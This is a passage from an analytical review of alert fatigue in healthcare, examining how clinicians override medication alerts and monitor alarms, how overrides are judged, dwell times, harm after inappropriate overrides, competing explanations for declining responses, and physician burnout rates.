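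A low override rate for one type of alert doesn't mean that the few overrides are sound. In the intensive care units that Poly and colleagues describe, prescribers overrode nearly every kidney alert, and reviewers judged 87.5% of those overrides appropriate. Prescribers almost always obeyed the alerts for older patients, but reviewers judged only 14.3% of the overrides appropriate, though there were just 21 of them.

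The password system is the clearest case of physicians overriding a warning they have paid attention to. A physician who has contacted a pharmacist, heard the objection and received a password knows about the danger, so alert fatigue cannot explain the override, even if the decision is wrong.

### How reviewers judge an override

Most studies judge overrides in a similar way. A group of physicians, pharmacists and sometimes nurses writes criteria for when overriding each type of alert is appropriate, based on guidelines and experience. Two reviewers then read the patient's chart separately and decide whether the override met them. They settle disagreements by discussion or ask a third reviewer.

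Rehr, Wong and colleagues (2018), in *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from “Inaccurate Warning” Overrides*, give their criteria in detail:

- An allergy override was inappropriate if the patient had the recorded allergy, the reaction involved the immune system, the patient had not tolerated the drug since, and staff were not deliberately desensitising the patient to it.
- A kidney override was inappropriate if the patient's kidneys were impaired and the prescriber had not adjusted the dose to match.
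- An overdose override was inappropriate if no published literature supported the dose, even allowing for the patient's condition.
- An interaction override was inappropriate if the combination put the patient at risk of the harm in question, however rare that harm was.

Reviewers who use the same criteria usually agree. Researchers measure this with kappa, which compares the reviewers' actual agreement with the agreement they would reach by chance:

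kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Poly and colleagues report values of 0.79 to 0.97. The reviewers in Seoul reached only 0.47 on whether an alert was useful and 0.28 on whether the physician had responded well. The second figure is less poor than it looks, because two reviewers who each approve of 92.4% of responses would agree on about 86% by chance, and a kappa of 0.28 then corresponds to agreement on about 90%. The disagreements are mainly about the few responses that a reviewer thought were wrong, which are the ones a safety study is meant to find.

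Close agreement among the reviewers in one study is weak evidence that reviewers in another would reach the same verdicts. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) judged 68.2% of interaction overrides appropriate among outpatients seen between 2009 and 2011. They sampled eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates. Poly and colleagues also list a study by an overlapping team, covering outpatients in the same three years, in which reviewers judged only 12% of interaction overrides appropriate. The override rates in the two studies were nearly the same, at about 60%.

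Results differed even more between two studies of the intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital. Rehr and colleagues examined 15 overrides of drug interaction alerts and found that none was appropriate. In a larger study, which overlapped with theirs by several months, 82.0% were appropriate. Most of the alerts in both studies concerned drugs that lengthen the QT interval, the time the heart takes to reset electrically after each beat. A long QT interval can lead to a fatal heart rhythm, but in most patients it doesn't.

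Much of this difference comes from the choice of cases. Rehr and colleagues looked only at overrides for which the prescriber had picked "Inaccurate warning" from a list of reasons, which happened in 268 of 26,501 overrides. Interaction alerts are rarely inaccurate in the literal sense, because the patient usually is on both drugs. The rest of the difference comes from the strict criterion, which counted an override as inappropriate if there was any real risk. The 0% at the bottom of Poly and colleagues' range for interaction alerts is therefore based on 15 unusual cases.

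The Leuven hospital's test was much more lenient because its pharmacists asked whether anything needed changing at the time of the review, rather than whether the patient had ever been at risk. They reviewed 14,320 overrides of very severe interaction alerts and recommended a change in 453 cases, or 3.2%, which matches the lowest figure in O'Sullivan and colleagues' range. About half of the hospital's alerts concerned two blood thinners. The software looked for conflicting prescriptions up to seven days apart, so it often gave an alert when a doctor was replacing one drug with the other. The pharmacists checked 8,159 of these overrides and found the patient still on both drugs in only 88.

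The share of overrides judged appropriate also depends on which alerts the software gives. In Poly and colleagues' figures for the Boston intensive care units, the share of kidney overrides that reviewers considered appropriate rose from 27% in 2009–2011 to 87.5% in 2016–2017. This was probably because the alerts had become worse, not because doctors had become much more careful. Between the two studies, the hospital had replaced its own software, which it had tuned for years, with a commercial system. Half of the kidney overrides now involved warnings about potassium, magnesium and other electrolytes, which the old system had never given and the researchers considered clinically insignificant.

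Reviewers can also be too generous. Many of the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed accepted an override if the prescriber's stated reason fitted the criteria. The most common reason was "will monitor", but nobody confirmed that these prescribers had been aware of the danger or had monitored the patient before overriding. Charts can also make a sound decision look careless, because they omit much of what the clinician knew at the time. A favourable verdict applies only to the decision, so a doctor who dismisses a useless alert without reading it is rated the same as one who considered it.

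### Measuring fatigue as a change over time

A change in how clinicians respond to alerts might show fatigue, even if a single override rate can't. The 22 systematic reviews that Ray and colleagues examined offer little help with measuring such a change, because they mostly reported the number of alerts (12 reviews), override rates (ten) or acceptance rates (ten). Only one review defined alert fatigue, and it did so by counting alerts. It suggested a better approach for future work, which is to count inappropriate overrides and measure mental workload or desensitisation separately.

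Ray and colleagues propose testing for alert fatigue by looking for a sustained fall in appropriate responses. The test needs a baseline because alerts presumably take time to wear people down. The fall has to last because a busy winter or a staff shortage can reduce appropriate responses for a few weeks without any alert fatigue.

An override rate that rises for years does not by itself show alert fatigue. Pharmaceutical Press' *What is alert fatigue in healthcare?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 611,000 allergy alerts at two US hospitals, in which the override rate climbed to about 88% over ten years. Fatigue could explain the rise, but so could more wrong entries accumulating in patients' allergy lists. Rehr and colleagues found that 40 of 48 allergy overrides were appropriate, often because the patient had since taken the drug safely, but staff corrected only one of the 48 allergy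 entries. The others could set off the same alert the next time the drug was ordered.

The proposed measure has a weakness when most alerts are useless. In the table above, the clinician who accepts every fifth alert unread gives the right response 77% of the time. If that clinician starts dismissing every alert, the figure rises to 95%, so the measure would record an improvement even though the clinician now dismisses the useful alerts too. The measure would work better if researchers applied it only to the useful alerts, or at least reported those separately.

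Researchers would need about 290 useful alerts in each period they compare to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 70% in the share that clinicians act on. If only 7% of alerts are useful, as in Seoul, they would have to review about 4,000 alerts per period, including the accepted ones. The criteria for judging alerts and the mix of alerts would also have to stay the same throughout, which is hard in a hospital that keeps updating its software.

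To validate the measure, Ray and colleagues suggest also testing whether such a fall in responses is associated with the number and relevance of the alerts, and with signs of mental overload, distrust or desensitisation in the people who receive them. If responses declined just as much where alerts were few and accurate, the measure would be reflecting something else.

They also suggest that fatigue should produce similar override rates for all types of alert. If clinicians wrongly override one type far more than others, they may be misjudging that danger, or the alert may be badly designed. Cutting the number of alerts would then be the wrong remedy, though explaining the danger more clearly might help. This reasoning is plausible, but the junior doctors interviewed by Newton and colleagues grew tired of particular types of alert and still read others, so uneven override rates are weak evidence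 against fatigue.

### What dwell time can show

Dwell time, the number of seconds an alert stays open, is much easier to measure because the computer records it automatically. The largest set of these measurements comes from Duke University Health System in North Carolina. *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System* (2019) covers 1,226,644 interruptive alerts that 3,796 physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners received there over 17 months. The researchers left out drug-interaction alerts because they could not time them, so the results don't cover the alerts in the two override meta-analyses.

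Clinicians closed 67% of the inpatient alerts in under three seconds and 26% in under two. In outpatient clinics they closed 39% in under three seconds. Adults read about four words a second, so clinicians who closed an alert that quickly had time to read at most about a dozen words, too few to finish a long message.

Clinicians who closed an alert in under two seconds may still have recognised it at a glance. The Duke researchers accept this, but think habit probably explains a large proportion of these quick closures. They had no information on whether the responses were right or changed anyone's treatment.

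During the study, Duke introduced an alert for patients with uncontrolled blood pressure that asked clinicians to choose or type an explanation of what they planned to do. The median dwell time was ten seconds in the first two months, then fell to six in the third month and stayed there. Fatigue could explain the drop, but so could learning, since clinicians who learn where the options are get faster without paying less attention. The levelling off fits learning at least as well as fatigue. To tell which it was, researchers would need to know whether clinicians gave less accurate explanations, or adjusted fewer patients' treatment, as dwell time fell.

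Long dwell times are ambiguous too. Clinicians spent a median of 5.2 seconds on alerts about patient safety and 2.6 seconds on the others. They may have taken safety more seriously, but the safety alerts were also rare (4.3% of the total) and more often required clinicians to type something or change an order, which can add time. Inpatient alerts that required a written or menu reply took a median of 7.1 seconds, compared with just over two seconds for those that needed a single click.

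Dwell times do measure how much time alerts take. The median clinician saw 12 alerts a month, and median total dwell time was 49 seconds a month for inpatient alerts and 28 seconds for outpatient ones. The 5% of clinicians with the most alerts saw 41% of all alerts, averaging 169 alerts and about 13 minutes in each month they worked. Because even 13 minutes a month is little, the researchers concluded that interruption and irrelevance are more likely causes of fatigue than lost time.

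Dwell time is probably most useful to a hospital for finding alerts that deserve a closer look. If nearly everyone closes an alert in under two seconds, someone should check whether it helps patients. Newton and colleagues recommend asking clinicians about their experience as well as using objective measures, which would help distinguish quick recognition from indifference.

### Harm after inappropriate overrides

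Five of the 23 studies in Poly and colleagues' review compared adverse drug events (injuries from a medicine) after appropriate and inappropriate overrides, and all five found more after inappropriate ones. Three of the five come from the intensive care units of the same Boston hospital, so the five results are not fully independent.

The most detailed study, published in 2018 by the clinical pharmacist Adrian Wong and his team, examined 2,448 overrides. Two pharmacists judged 81.6% of them appropriate. Other reviewers, who did not know those verdicts, then looked for injuries among the patients who had received the drug. Poly and colleagues report that these reviewers found 16.5 events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. The sixfold difference remained after adjustment for age, sex and severity of illness. The gap was widest for kidney alerts, with 30.8 events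 per 100 inappropriate overrides and none after appropriate ones.

Most of these events had an uncertain cause or showed up only on a test. The reviewers classed 52 of the 56 as possible rather than definite, meaning something other than the drug could have caused them. The most common was a prolonged QT interval on a heart tracing. One patient died a few days after their heart stopped. They had arrived with a dangerously long QT interval and were taking ritonavir, an antiviral drug, when a prescriber overrode an alert and added trazodone, a sedating antidepressant. They were also receiving quetiapine for agitation. The reviewers thought the override might have contributed to the death.

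The sixfold figure applies only to patients who received the drug, and most inappropriate overrides did not lead to a dose. The published rates imply that roughly 80 of the 450 inappropriate overrides did, and that about 13 of the 56 events followed those doses. The other 43 or so events followed overrides that the pharmacists had approved. Counted per override instead of per drug given, the rates are about 2.9 events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.2 per 100 approved ones, a much smaller difference.

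The team's study of alerts for high doses, *Evaluation of Harm Associated with High Dose-Range Clinical Decision Support Overrides* (Wong, Rehr and colleagues, 2018), shows the same pattern. The researchers judged 1,259 overrides appropriate and 159 inappropriate. Patients received the drug after 63% of the appropriate overrides but only 13% of the inappropriate ones. The researchers think that pharmacists, nurses or later prescribers may have caught the other inappropriate orders.

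One paper reports 5.0 events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 1.3 per 100 appropriate ones, a fourfold difference. But the first rate comes from one event among 20 patients' orders, and the second from ten events among 791. In the one event, a patient with a kidney injury became confused on an unreduced dose of the antibiotic cefepime. The paper gives a p-value below 0.001, which these counts don't support. If the 11 events had fallen at random among the 811 orders, at least one would have been among the 20 about 24% of the time. When events are counted per override rather than per order, inappropriate overrides had slightly fewer events than appropriate ones, at 0.6 per 100 compared with 0.8.

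The same study found 15 overrides, about 1% of the total, that looked like data-entry errors, such as an extra zero or a dose by body weight entered in place of a fixed dose. The body-weight error resembles the one that led to Pablo Garcia's overdose. These 15 were mixed in with appropriate overrides, including those of all 262 alerts for insulin infusions.

An earlier retrospective study by Adrian Wong's team covered more than 47,000 overridden alerts. Most were overridden appropriately and without harm, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017). The researchers identified seven adverse events, which were more likely after inappropriate overrides, but seven events are too few to estimate how much more likely.

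In all of this research, reviewers call an override inappropriate largely because the patient was at real risk from the drug, so these patients are likely to have more adverse events however the prescriber responds to the alert. Some would have had the same injury even if the prescriber had read the warning, kept the drug for good reasons and watched the patient closely. The studies give reasonable evidence that reviewers can identify dangerous orders, but they don't establish how many injuries clinicians would have prevented by obeying the alerts.

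## How repetition and workload change the response to a warning

Clinicians can stop responding to useful alerts for at least four reasons: overload, desensitisation, habit and learned distrust. Researchers often call all of them alert fatigue, but each has a different cause and should produce a different pattern of responses.

### Four explanations

Overload occurs when alerts and other work require more attention than the clinician has. A doctor who opens a chart and gets ten alerts may not have time to work out which two matter. Desensitisation is a weakening response to something that keeps recurring, much as people stop hearing a clock tick. Habit is an automatic response to a familiar cue, so a doctor who has closed the same box hundreds of times closes the next one without deciding to. Learned distrust is a judgement based on experience. Clinicians who find an alert is usually wrong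 stop acting on it, as many students did in the cry-wolf experiments.

| Explanation | When the response should be weakest | What should restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Overload | Several alerts at once, complicated patients, busy shifts | A lighter load, with immediate effect |
| Desensitisation | After long exposure to one alert, even an accurate one | A break from the alert, or a new appearance |
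| Habit | When an alert looks like one the clinician usually dismisses | A different appearance, or a different action to close it |
| Learned distrust | After many false alarms, however few alerts there are now | Better accuracy, once clinicians have noticed it |

These causes can reinforce each other. An overloaded doctor may start to dismiss alerts unread, and the habit may persist on quiet days. If clinicians respond less to repeated alerts, any of the four causes could be responsible. The cause is especially hard to identify here because repeated alerts add to the load, become familiar, and often contain nothing the clinician didn't already know.

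### Reminders in primary care

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested overload and desensitisation using three and a half years of records from a network of health centres in and around New York City. The 112 clinicians (93 physicians and 19 nurse practitioners) received about 1.27 million care reminders and 326,000 drug alerts. The reminders covered care such as vaccines and diabetes tests, and usually appeared when a clinician opened a patient's record. Clinicians accepted a reminder by clicking "accept" or opening the set of orders it suggested. The median clinician accepted 19.4% of reminders.

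Clinicians' acceptance rate was 30% lower in relative terms for each additional reminder they received per visit (for example, 14% instead of 20%). Repeats, meaning reminders that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year, made up 26% of the median clinician's reminders. Each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeats was associated with a 10% lower acceptance rate.

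The 30% figure can also be expressed as reminders accepted per visit. A clinician who accepts 20% of three reminders accepts 0.6 per visit, and one who accepts 14% of four accepts 0.56, so the number accepted barely changes. Clinicians may have time for only so many reminders, which would be a form of overload. But the result would be the same if the additional reminders didn't apply to the patients.

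The number of patients or encounters a clinician had in a year made no detectable difference to acceptance. For every 100 additional encounters, acceptance was 1% higher, with a confidence interval from zero to 2%. The estimate is precise, but annual encounters are a poor measure of workload, because a doctor who works two frantic days a week can have fewer of them than one who works five calm days. Ancker and colleagues had no information on time pressure, noise, interruptions or multitasking.

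The analysis also used averages for each clinician, so it compared clinicians who usually get many reminders with those who usually get few. It doesn't show that the same clinician responds less at a visit with five reminders than at a visit with two. Clinicians who get many reminders may differ in other ways, such as how ill their patients are. Ancker and colleagues adjusted for the average number of illnesses per patient, but another result suggests that they missed something. Each additional drug alert per visit was associated with almost double the acceptance of reminders, although overload would be expected to lower it. They suspect that an unmeasured factor, such as the number of drugs patients take, explains this. If so, a similar factor could explain part of the 30% fall.

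The results for drug alerts provide little evidence about whether repetition or workload lowers acceptance, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of these alerts and the rate had almost no room to fall. Nurse practitioners were more than four times as likely as physicians to accept a drug alert, but they still accepted only 0.9%.

When a clinician overrode the first reminder for a patient, the chance of overriding a later one that year was 87.9%, compared with 51.9% when the clinician accepted the first. For drug alerts, the figures were 99.9% and 58.4%. Habit could explain this pattern, but so could a reason for overriding that still applied. For example, a patient who refuses a flu vaccine in October will probably refuse it in November.

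### Alerts seen over the previous 90 days

In *Distinct components of alert fatigue in physicians' responses*, Murad, Tsugawa and colleagues (2022) avoided some of these problems by following a single alert across visits. At UCLA Health in Los Angeles, a passive alert appeared when a patient's questionnaire answers suggested at least mild depression. Physicians could respond by adding a diagnosis, opening a link to guidance, or recording that they had started treatment, that they had made a referral or that the patient had refused. The study covered 55,649 visits to 418 physicians. For each visit, the researchers counted all the non-drug alerts the physician had seen in the previous 90 days.

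| Alerts seen in the previous 90 days | Adjusted chance of a response | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 125 | 39.3% | 1 (reference) |
| 125 to 333 | 42.0% | 1.12 |
| 334 to 720 | 31.5% | 0.71 |
| More than 720 | 19.8% | 0.38 |

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A 39.3% chance gives odds of 0.65 and a 19.8% chance gives odds of 0.25. Dividing the second by the first gives an odds ratio of 0.38. The most exposed physicians were about half as likely to respond as the least exposed (19.8% versus 39.3%). The slightly higher response in the second group suggests that moderate exposure does no harm, and it may make the alerts more familiar and easier to use.

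Other alerts in the same visit had less effect. The adjusted chance of a response was 35.2% when the depression alert appeared alone and 29.7% when three or more others appeared with it. The difference was clear only among physicians in the middle two exposure groups. Physicians with little recent exposure may have had enough attention to handle the extra alerts, and those with the most may have responded so rarely that extra alerts made no difference.

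The timing of the decline in responses fits desensitisation, habit or learned distrust better than overload within the visit. Physicians responded at 50% to 60% of visits until June 2019, when the average number of competing alerts per visit doubled from 0.6 to 1.2. The response rate then declined gradually over many months, starting before a major upgrade of the record system in November 2019 and before the pandemic. If overload within the visit were the main cause, the rate should have dropped as soon as the new alerts arrived.

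Murad and colleagues also ran an analysis that removed stable differences between physicians, and the results hardly changed. The decline therefore can't be due to some physicians being less conscientious than others. But the researchers didn't adjust for the date, and exposure rose over time, so other changes in those years could have contributed. Physicians may have become familiar with the alert's advice, for example, or found another place to record the same information.

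The count of recent alerts also partly reflects workload, because a physician who sees more patients receives more alerts. A physician can also treat depression without responding to the alert. Psychiatrists responded at only 7.8% of visits, compared with 35.2% for specialists in internal medicine, and psychiatrists were very unlikely to be neglecting depression. Physicians of all kinds responded more often to patients with worse questionnaire scores, and the odds of a response rose about 5% per point. Those who still used the alert seem to have paid attention to the patient's condition.

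### Does a single alert wear out?

If desensitisation to a particular alert matters, clinicians should respond to the alert most when it is new. Ancker and colleagues looked for this pattern in 46 clinicians' monthly acceptance rates for six reminders that the health centres introduced during the study. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one reminder, which was for flu vaccination in patients over 65. That fall may have another explanation, because more of those patients would have had the vaccine elsewhere by late in the season. Acceptance of two other reminders rose slowly for six months and then slowly declined, and the remaining three showed no clear pattern.

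Six reminders are too few to rule out desensitisation. The clinicians were already receiving thousands of reminders a year in the same system, so they may have stopped noticing reminders in general before these six appeared. In that case, the response rate to a new reminder would start low and have little room to fall.

Embi and Leonard's *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts* (2012) studied 178 physicians who received alerts about a clinical trial that was recruiting patients. Their response rate fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. Health Data Management's *Study: Clinical Trial Alerts in EHRs Have Limitations* gives the rate of decline as 2.7% every two weeks, while Ancker and colleagues describe it as 2.7% a week. Two weeks fits the other figures better, because a weekly decline of that size would have taken the response rate down to about 19%.

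These physicians saw few trial alerts. The analysis included 907, according to Fierce Healthcare's *EHR alerts help recruit patients for clinical trials*, or about five per physician over 36 weeks. That seems too few to cause fatigue. The physicians may instead have lost interest in the trial or already approached the patients they thought suitable. Embi and Leonard randomly assigned which physicians received the alerts, but that doesn't show why responses fell over time among those who did.

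A much larger study comes from the hospital in Seoul where doctors overrode 61.9% of passive drug alerts. In *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate*, Cha, Jung and colleagues (2020) analysed 2.7 million alerts to 993 doctors over the 18 months after the hospital introduced a new record system. The override rate began to rise after month 12 and averaged about five percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first 12. The increase was larger among doctors who received more alerts, and larger among trainees and fellows (doctors in advanced training) than among professors. The researchers included only doctors who had ordered drugs in every month, so an influx of new staff can't explain the rise.

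A year's delay before overrides rose doesn't fit simple desensitisation, which should begin with the first repetitions. Cha and colleagues report that alerts also became more frequent after the first year, so the load may have increased. They didn't judge whether any override was appropriate, so the rise could also have come from doctors learning over that year which dose warnings they could safely ignore.

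### Nurses and bedside alarms

Researchers can record exactly how long a nurse takes to respond to a bedside monitor, though these monitors aren't decision-support software in the sense used here. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed the care of 40 patients at a children's hospital in Philadelphia for *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015). They classed an alarm as non-actionable if it was technically wrong or did not call for treatment or a consultation. Of the alarms for clinical conditions, 87.1% were non-actionable in intensive care and 99.0% on the general ward.

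The researchers then measured how long nurses took to respond to alarms that could signal a threat to life and sounded while no clinician was in the room. Timing stopped when the nurse entered or looked in through a window or door. The researchers grouped these alarms by how many non-actionable ones the same patient had set off in the previous two hours.

| Unit | Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Alarms studied | Half answered within | Three-quarters answered within |
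|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 0–29 | 70 | 1.6 min | 8.0 min |
| Intensive care | 30–79 | 122 | 6.3 min | 17.8 min |
| Intensive care | 80 or more | 27 | 16.0 min | 28.4 min |
| Ward | 0–29 | 159 | 9.8 min | 17.8 min |
| Ward | 30–79 | 211 | 11.6 min | 22.4 min |
| Ward | 80 or more | 58 | 8.3 min | 57.6 min |

In intensive care, nurses responded more slowly at each higher level of exposure to non-actionable alarms. The ward results were less regular. After 80 or more of these alarms, the median response was slightly faster than after the fewest, but a quarter of alarms went unanswered for almost an hour. Typical response times, estimated with statistical models, rose from 2.8 to 8.5 minutes in intensive care and from 7.7 to 15.6 minutes on the ward.

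Bonafide and colleagues studied only 36 nurses, so they could not adjust for workload or how ill the children were. A nurse who is out of the room may be caring for another patient, so a long delay doesn't necessarily mean the nurse ignored the alarm. Most clinical alarms also sent a text message to the nurse's phone, but it contained only the room number and the word "monitor". A nurse who had just seen the child kicking off a sensor could reasonably have guessed the cause.

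A later study by Bonafide's team, covering 100 children, 38 nurses and 551 hours of video, suggests that nurses often guess correctly which alarms matter. Becker's Hospital Review's *Study: These factors impact nurse response time to bedside monitor alarms* reports that only 50 of 11,745 alarms were actionable and that the adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes. But the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* reports that nurses responded to the actionable alarms in less than a minute on average. Fifty alarms are a small sample, but the contrast is a good reason not to assume that a nurse who responds slowly to harmless alarms will be equally slow in an emergency.

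Nurses with less than a year's experience responded faster than their colleagues. The more experienced nurses may have become desensitised to warnings or learned to distrust them, but new nurses may also be more anxious about missing something.

Emergency department staff also seem to keep responding quickly to the most urgent alarms when alarms become more frequent. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 396,011 monitor alarms at three Swedish hospitals. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm a high-severity alarm and 132 seconds to confirm a low-severity one. An additional 128 alarms an hour, which would roughly double the usual rate in the two busier departments, added one second to the high-severity response. Fewer than five additional alarms an hour added one second to the low-severity response. If the relationship is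 linear, doubling the alarms in a busy department would add about 25 seconds to the low-severity response. The high-severity estimate is very uncertain, and confirming an alarm is only the first step in helping the patient. But the difference fits staff giving priority to serious alarms better than it fits simple desensitisation to sound, which should have slowed both responses.

### How far the findings agree

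In New York, Ancker and colleagues tested whether clinicians accept a reminder less often as it gets older. In Los Angeles, Murad and colleagues tested whether physicians respond less to one alert after seeing many alerts of every kind. Their apparently conflicting results can both be true if an alert loses its effect mainly because of the other alerts around it.

The clinicians in New York also received far more alerts. Their median of 4,227 reminders a year is about 1,040 every 90 days, well above the threshold of 720 for Murad's most exposed group. If responses level off at such high exposure, Ancker and colleagues had little chance of finding a further decline.

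But this doesn't account for the effect of several alerts in one visit. In Los Angeles, other alerts in the same visit made no clear difference to the physicians with the highest recent exposure. In New York, where exposure was even higher, clinicians who received more reminders per visit accepted a much smaller share. The total they had seen over months probably doesn't explain this, because clinicians with more encounters a year saw more reminders in total but didn't accept fewer of them.

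Other field research is inconclusive. Ancker and colleagues cite a review that found no relationship across studies between the number of drug alerts and the share overridden, and a later study with the same result. They also cite a chart review of drug-interaction alerts in which the number of non-critical alerts shown at the same time was the only factor associated with *inappropriate* overrides. That result is more relevant to safety than a change in the overall override rate, because it concerns overrides that reviewers had identified as wrong.

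A serious problem with the observational studies is that cause and effect may run in both directions. If a doctor ignores a reminder about an overdue test, the reminder may return at the next visit. Ignoring reminders can therefore increase both their number and the share that are repeats, and researchers would then find that clinicians who receive more reminders accept fewer. Similarly, a loose sensor keeps setting off alarms until a nurse fixes it, so a slow response can add to the number of alarms that came before it. Comparing each physician only with themselves, as Murad and colleagues did, doesn't remove this problem, because a physician who starts to ignore alerts may then see more of them.

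Sicker patients set off more alerts, and clinicians are more likely to have good reasons to depart from standard advice when treating them. Alert counts and override rates would therefore rise together even if every clinician read every alert.

An experiment that randomly varied the number of irrelevant alerts, while keeping one useful alert the same for everyone, would give a much clearer answer. The alarm experiments by Manzey and colleagues came close to this, and they support both learned distrust and overload as explanations, though their participants were all students. The field studies provide good evidence that heavy exposure to alerts is associated with low response in hospitals and clinics, but weaker evidence that one causes the other. They give little reason to think that a useful alert loses its effect simply because it is old.

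### Where the response breaks down

Logs show that a clinician didn't act on an alert, but not at which step the response failed. Newton and colleagues analysed their interviews with 20 junior doctors using a model that divides handling information into four steps: noticing, reading, judging and acting on it. The doctors described failures at every step.

The alerts that doctors failed to notice were mainly passive ones. One doctor described alerts as "part of the furniture" and expected to overlook the occasional notice that a prescription was about to expire. Interviews probably underestimate this problem, because doctors can't report alerts they never saw.

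When reading alerts, doctors closed the ones they recognised by sight. One described this as "it's an ECG one, cancel". This is the clearest evidence of habit, and the habit is riskier when alerts look alike. Another doctor said that allergy and drug-interaction warnings often look the same, so they take longer to tell apart. Bright colours may help only for a while. A third doctor thought that anyone who had seen an alert 20 times in a day would stop paying attention, whether it was "in red or rainbow or purple".

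A doctor may also judge an alert by an earlier decision about it. One doctor had read an alert once and decided it wasn't relevant, and by the next day would have forgotten which drugs it mentioned but still dismissed it. Some doctors had become suspicious of alerts in general after seeing many that didn't apply, which suggests that irrelevant alerts can lead doctors to distrust relevant ones too.

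Clinicians sometimes failed to act for reasons unrelated to attention. Junior doctors prescribe drugs that senior doctors have chosen, and one said of such orders that "you just do it". Some didn't know the correct response because nobody had taught them. When an alert went to a whole team, each member could assume that somebody else would deal with it. None of the four explanations covers these cases, and reducing the number of alerts would not fix them.

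Some doctors broke the habit of dismissing alerts after making a mistake or moving to a new role, but it tended to come back. One explained that after a long time without a problem, "your brain kind of becomes complacent again". Learned distrust would work in a similar way, because the many harmless dismissals that follow a vivid, harmful mistake make the danger seem small.

### Time pressure, long shifts and interruptions

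The doctors in Newton's study said that alert fatigue was worse on after-hours shifts, when they were short of time and had to cover several wards. They also mentioned late nights and the end of a shift. Tiredness can't explain why some also found alerts harder to deal with at the very start of a shift, when they did not yet know enough about the patients to respond properly.

General practitioners report similar problems with time. Litchfield (2025), in *Understanding “Alert Fatigue” in Primary Care*, reviewed nine studies of their views and found that shorter consultations kept them from dealing with many reminders. But they also valued reminders in busy settings because the reminders made them consider a decision. Time pressure may therefore make warnings both more useful and harder to read.

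These are clinicians' own accounts. The later Philadelphia study provides the most direct measurements of how responses change over a long shift. Nurses took about 15% longer to respond to bedside alarms with each hour of the shift, according to Becker's Hospital Review. At that rate, response times double in about five hours. Tiredness is one possible cause, but a nurse late in a shift has also heard more false alarms, knows the patients better and may have other tasks to finish.

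The same study measures workload better than the annual totals from New York do. Nurses responsible for one patient responded in 3.5 minutes, compared with 10.6 minutes for nurses with two or more. Part of that difference is unavoidable, because a nurse can't be in two rooms at once. The finding may not apply to doctors whose alerts appear on the screen they are already using.

Ancker and colleagues describe a laboratory study by van der Sijs and other researchers in which clinicians used a simulated system under time constraints. The clinicians handled eight of 211 software alerts wrongly by acting automatically, without conscious attention. Ancker and colleagues give this as 13%, but eight out of 211 is just under 4%, so one of the figures must be wrong. They also report no comparison with clinicians who had more time, so the result shows that such errors occur under time pressure but not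 how many the pressure caused.

Some studies of tired clinicians measure prescribing choices late in a clinic or medical errors after a night without sleep, but not how clinicians respond to software. Fatigue could affect those responses differently. A tired doctor might dismiss more alerts to save effort, or accept whatever the software suggests for the same reason. If tired doctors also make more prescribing errors, a larger share of the alerts they see will be correct. Dismissing the same proportion of alerts at 3 a.m. as at noon would then put more patients in danger.

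Interruptive alerts, like other interruptions, are difficult to separate from the rest of a clinician's workload. A doctor in Newton's study described holding six pieces of information in mind when an alert appeared, and perhaps losing two of them. Others said that alerts on opening a chart came at the wrong moment. One had opened the chart with a specific goal and got an alert about updating the patient's resuscitation plan, which wasn't a priority right then. A doctor who closes such an alert intending to return to it has another task to remember.

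## Burnout as a cause and a result

Workload changes from one shift to the next, but burnout lasts for months, so it could affect a clinician's response to alerts even on a quiet day. Alerts could also add to burnout. Researchers have mostly studied both possibilities indirectly, using inbox messages in place of decision-support alerts and self-reported errors in place of overrides.

### How common is burnout?

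In the American Medical Association's 2025 survey data, 41.9% of US physicians had at least one symptom of burnout, down from 48.2% in 2023 and 43.2% in 2024 (Berg, 2026, *Physician burnout rate continues to decline, falling to nearly 42%*). The data come from nearly 19,000 responses at 106 health systems and other organisations in the association's assessment programme. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points, but this sample isn't random. Organisations that measure their doctors' burnout may also do more about it, and a change in which organisations take part could move the figure by a point or two.

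The definition of burnout can greatly change its measured rate. *Association of Electronic Health Record Inbasket Message Characteristics With Physician Burnout* (Baxter, Radha Saseendrakumar and colleagues, 2022) analysed answers from 609 physicians at the University of California San Diego, who rated their burnout from 1 (no symptoms) to 5 (completely burnt out). Researchers using this question usually count a score of 3 or more as burnout, which gives a rate of 50.4%. But most of the physicians counted this way chose 3, which meant they were "beginning to burn out" and had one or more symptoms. With a cut-off of 4, the rate would be about 9%, and only five physicians chose the highest score.

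Non-response adds more uncertainty. Of the 1,038 eligible physicians, 609 responded. The true rate at the usual cut-off could be anywhere from about 30%, if none of the others was burnt out, to 71%, if all of them were. Neither extreme is likely, but burnt-out doctors could plausibly be either more or less willing than their colleagues to answer a survey about burnout.

Figures from other countries use different definitions of burnout. A third of UK trainee doctors report a high or very high degree of burnout, according to *Associations of physician burnout with career engagement and quality of patient care* (Hodkinson, Zhou and colleagues, 2022). *The Role of Burnout in the Association between Work-Related Factors* (Saavedra Rionda, Cortés-García and Moral Jiménez, 2021) found high burnout in 48.9% of 237 Spanish residents. In a Canadian survey described in *The Impact of Digital Hospitals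 on Patient and Clinician Experience*, 24.5% of 208 physicians had one or more symptoms of burnout. That definition appears similar to the American Medical Association's, but the rate is much lower. Hodkinson and colleagues also cite a review of 43 studies from low- and middle-income countries, in which rates ranged from 2.5% to 87.9%. Differences in working conditions alone are unlikely to explain such a wide range.

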